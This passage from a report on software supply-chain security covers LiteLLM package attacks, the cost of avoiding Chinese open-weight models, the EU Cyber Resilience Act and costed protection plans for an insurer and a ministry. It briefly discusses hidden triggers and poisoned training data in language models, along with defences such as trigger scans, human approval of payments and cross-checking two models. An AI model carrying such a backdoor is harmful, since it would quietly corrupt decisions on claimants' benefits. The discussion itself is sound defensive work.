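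Customers outside the United States can apply the Kaspersky argument to American suppliers. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. A month earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court. Privileged access is dangerous even when nobody intends harm. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which also works in the kernel, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

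American companies can fight their government in court, as Apple did publicly in 2016, which is a real difference from Russia and China. This legal recourse helps foreign customers less than American ones, because section 702 directives cover the messages of foreigners abroad and mostly stay secret.

Opponents of Chinese models also worry about dependence. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that wide adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing acts. This argument is stronger for services and future versions than for a model the firm already has, because a downloaded copy keeps working even if its developer stops releasing new versions. The licence also matters. According to Notebookcheck, Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement only from companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million, and a visible credit only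 in products with more than 100 million monthly users. Neither condition would affect an insurer that uses the model internally.

### What it costs to exclude Chinese models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each open-weight model trails the closed models anyone can buy. For each one, he looked for the first closed model to reach the same score on a common index.

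| Model | Score on 3 December 2026 | First closed model to reach it | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best Chinese open-weight model) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

A firm that wants an open-weight model but refuses Chinese ones therefore falls about three months further behind. The gap was larger until Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December. The ranking in the House report, which came out before then, put the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

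The difference may be larger or smaller for the insurance firm, because Raschka compared only major releases and a small firm would run a much smaller model than Kimi K3, which takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. Sorting claims also may not require the best model. The firm can measure the difference by testing both candidates on the same few hundred old claims.

Replacing a model that a firm already uses can be harder than choosing another at the start. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees it could stop using most of them almost immediately, but one, which was part of a larger system, might take up to six months to replace. Kaspersky's American customers had about 100 days from the announcement of the ban until updates stopped on 29 September 2024, a date given in Vumetric's *US bans Kaspersky antivirus software due to national security risks*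 (2024).

### Protections that don't depend on trust

Whichever countries' software the firm decides to accept, it can limit the harm a malicious component could do. The measures in this table work equally well against a Chinese backdoor, an American one and an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's password. The times are rough estimates for an administrator who knows the systems.

| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it | Time to set up |
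|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions with hash checks | Swapped files and unplanned updates | A version that was already bad when the firm chose it | 4 hours |
| Waiting period before updates | Malware that others discover within days | Backdoors that stay hidden for longer | 1 hour |
| Isolation | Harmful code spreading to other systems | Theft of whatever the program itself handles | 1–2 days |
| Blocked outgoing connections | Stolen data leaving; new instructions arriving | Data sent through a permitted address | Half a day |
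| Few stored secrets | Theft of passwords for other systems | Misuse of the passwords the program needs | Half a day |
| Logs on another machine | Nothing directly, but they show what happened | Events that nobody records or reads | 1 day |
| Tested exit | Being stuck with a bad or withdrawn product | Damage that has already happened | 2–5 days |

Pinning dependencies to fixed versions takes little work at first, but someone then has to choose each update, and known flaws stay in the program until they do. Accepting new versions automatically is riskier, as the March attack on LiteLLM showed.

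Isolation means running the gateway in its own container or virtual machine, without administrator rights or access to the claims database. This slows maintenance, because an administrator can no longer fix everything from one place. The firm can also block all outgoing connections except those to the few addresses the gateway needs, such as the hosted model provider's. This rule would have stopped the March malware from sending passwords to its look-alike address, but the firm has to update the list of permitted addresses whenever a provider changes them. An attacker could still send data out through a permitted service, for example by using their own account with the same model provider.

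The server with the open-weight model usually needs no internet connection. Weights can't open a connection by themselves, but a model can do harm through the tools people give it. If the model can only write a recommendation, a hidden trigger can at worst produce a bad recommendation. A member of staff should therefore approve payments above a certain amount and check a random sample of smaller ones. None of the technical measures in the table would catch a false claim once the model had approved it.

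The gateway needs some passwords and keys to connect to the models. The firm can give it separate keys with low spending limits, and none that open the rest of the firm's systems. The firm should also cancel a key as soon as it is exposed. LiteLLM's exposed master key still worked when the attacker used it 136 days later. Keys that expire after an hour are even better, although malware that is still running can steal the next one.

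Logs should record which version ran, when it ran, and which addresses it contacted. Without that record, a firm would struggle to find out afterwards whether a machine briefly ran a bad version. The logs should not contain the text of the claims, or they become another collection of medical data to protect. In a small firm, one person can review the logs in an hour or two a month.

The exit plan is the measure most likely to be written down but never tried. The firm tests it by switching off the gateway for an afternoon and checking whether staff can still sort claims, either by connecting directly to a model or by hand. It then repeats the test with a different model.

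### How long to wait before updating

Some installers, such as uv for Python and pnpm for JavaScript, can refuse any package younger than a chosen age. The LiteLLM attacks show why this rule helps.

| Attack | Time until removal or public warning | Would a one-day wait have helped? | Would a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM in October, PyPI packages | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM in March, PyPI packages | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes | Yes |
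| LiteLLM in October, container images | 2 hours 34 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| XZ Utils | About five weeks | No | No |
| SolarWinds | About nine months | No | No |

If the firm's server had fetched the newest version once a day at a random time, it would have had about an 11 percent chance of getting the March malware, because the files were available for 152 of that day's 1,440 minutes. A company whose systems reinstalled everything several times an hour would almost certainly have got it.

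The rule depends on someone else examining new packages first. In March, that was a company whose system the malware had crashed. If every customer waited a week, security companies would still scan new packages, but they would get less help from users who had installed the malware.

Waiting also delays repairs. When the Log4j flaw became public in December 2021, attackers began exploiting it widely within days, so a customer who waited a week for the fix would have been exposed during those attacks. The firm therefore needs an exception to the one-week wait for flaws that attackers are already exploiting in a feature it uses. Before an early update, a programmer should compare the package with the public source and read the changed lines, which takes less than half an hour for a small repair. If no one is available to do that, the firm can switch off the affected feature or limit who can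 reach the gateway until the week is over.

Attackers can exploit such exceptions by presenting malware as an urgent fix. Suppliers also face pressure to hurry, which is why LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule before the October attack.

### Component lists and the Cyber Resilience Act

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. If the firm has one for each of its programs, it can search them for "litellm 1.82.7" on the morning of an attack and know within minutes whether it is affected. Free tools can produce a list from an installed program in a few minutes. One of them is Trivy, the scanner that attackers tampered with to reach LiteLLM, so the firm should also pin and isolate whichever tool it uses.

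A list shows only what the tool recognised or the supplier declared. It would have included the bad version of LiteLLM without flagging it as bad. The House committees want an "AI bill of materials" that would also name the models inside a product. That would have helped Cursor's customers if Anysphere had filled it in honestly. But the House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing where it came from.

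European law is beginning to give customers more protection. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU and takes effect in stages.

| Date | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| Since 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting to the authorities within 24 hours of learning about them, and inform affected users |
| From 11 December 2027 | Keep a component list, check the components they take from others, and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years |

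For now, customers therefore rely mainly on the duty to inform users. The component list will have to cover at least the direct dependencies, but manufacturers will only have to show it to the authorities, so a customer who wants a copy will need to ask for it in the contract.

Under the Act, as under China's vulnerability rules, officials learn of flaws before a fix exists. Security specialists objected to this part of the Act in 2023. The European duty is narrower than China's because it applies only to flaws that somebody is already exploiting.

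The Act doesn't cover everything the insurance firm uses. It exempts volunteers who don't make a business of their software, and many of the gateway's dependencies come from such volunteers. The company behind LiteLLM sells a paid edition, so the Act probably covers at least that. It covers a hosted model only if the model is part of a product that somebody sells. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as software, since the Act defines software as computer code.

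### The decision for a small firm

Suppose the insurance firm has one administrator and can borrow a programmer for a few days. Its most likely attacker is a thief looking for passwords, as in both LiteLLM attacks. It should therefore protect its keys first and check the nationalities of the maintainers of 200 packages later, if at all.

| Priority | Task | Hours to set up | Hours a year afterwards |
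|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the gateway its own keys with spending limits; cancel old ones | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Fix versions and hashes; wait seven days before updating | 5 | 24 |
| 3 | Isolate the gateway and block unneeded connections | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | Put the open-weight model on a server without internet access | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | Compare two models on 400 old claims, with and without an irrelevant change | 20 | 10 |
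| 6 | Keep component lists, and logs on another machine | 8 | 24 |
| 7 | Practise working without the gateway and with another model | 16 | 8 |
| | Total | 75 | 84 |

At $150 an hour, this costs $11,250 to set up and then $12,600 a year, much less than having people read every weekly gateway update. If the firm has only one or two days, it should do the first two tasks, which take a total of nine hours.

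The firm can reasonably accept the gateway on these terms. For the medical claims, it should try one Chinese model and one American or European model. If they do about equally well, the American or European model is the safer purchase, mainly because a future ban or a nervous client could force the firm to drop the Chinese one. If the Chinese model is clearly better, the firm can use it on the disconnected server, with staff approving the larger payments. The hosted model should get no medical details and as few names as possible, whichever country its provider is in.

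### The decision for a ministry

A European ministry that uses the same software to decide on disability benefits faces a greater risk. A foreign intelligence service might want the ministry's records, and would have the patience for an attack like the one on XZ Utils, which a week's delay would not stop. The ministry also has the money to reduce that risk.

| Priority | Task | Hours to set up | Hours a year afterwards |
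|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The small firm's protections, plus separate networks and an internal copy of every package | 160 | 200 |
| 2 | Rebuild the gateway and the packages that handle passwords, and compare | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | Read the 50,000 most sensitive lines, then one gateway update a month | 125 | 150 |
| 4 | Test two models from different countries and scan them for triggers | 120 | 80 |
| 5 | Research the owners and maintainers of the 20 most sensitive packages | 40 | 20 |
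| 6 | Rehearse a full change of gateway and model | 80 | 80 |
| | Total | 585 | 630 |

That comes to about $88,000 to set up and $95,000 a year. The reading hours are based on a rate of 400 lines an hour and monthly updates of 5,000 lines. Containment still comes first, because it also works when reviewers miss something. The ministry may have to hire some reviewers from outside.

A model's country of origin should matter more to the ministry than to the insurance firm. The ministry can't rule out a trigger, a foreign government might have a motive to plant one, and avoiding Chinese models would leave the ministry about three months behind in model progress, which is less time than many public purchases take. But the ministry should ask the same questions of an American service. If it is unwilling to let a foreign court or agency obtain its claimants' records, it has to keep those records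 on its own servers.

The ministry could run two models on each case, say one American and one European, and send the case to an official whenever they disagree. A trigger planted by one developer would usually cause a disagreement. This roughly doubles the cost of computing, and it fails if both models were built from the same earlier model or trained on the same poisoned text, so the ministry has to ask how each was developed. One candidate comes from a Swiss public consortium, which according to Mozilla has released its model's weights, training data and training code.

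A ministry can also get contract terms that a small insurer can't, requiring a supplier to list every component, name any model its product is built on, and help the ministry move to a competitor.
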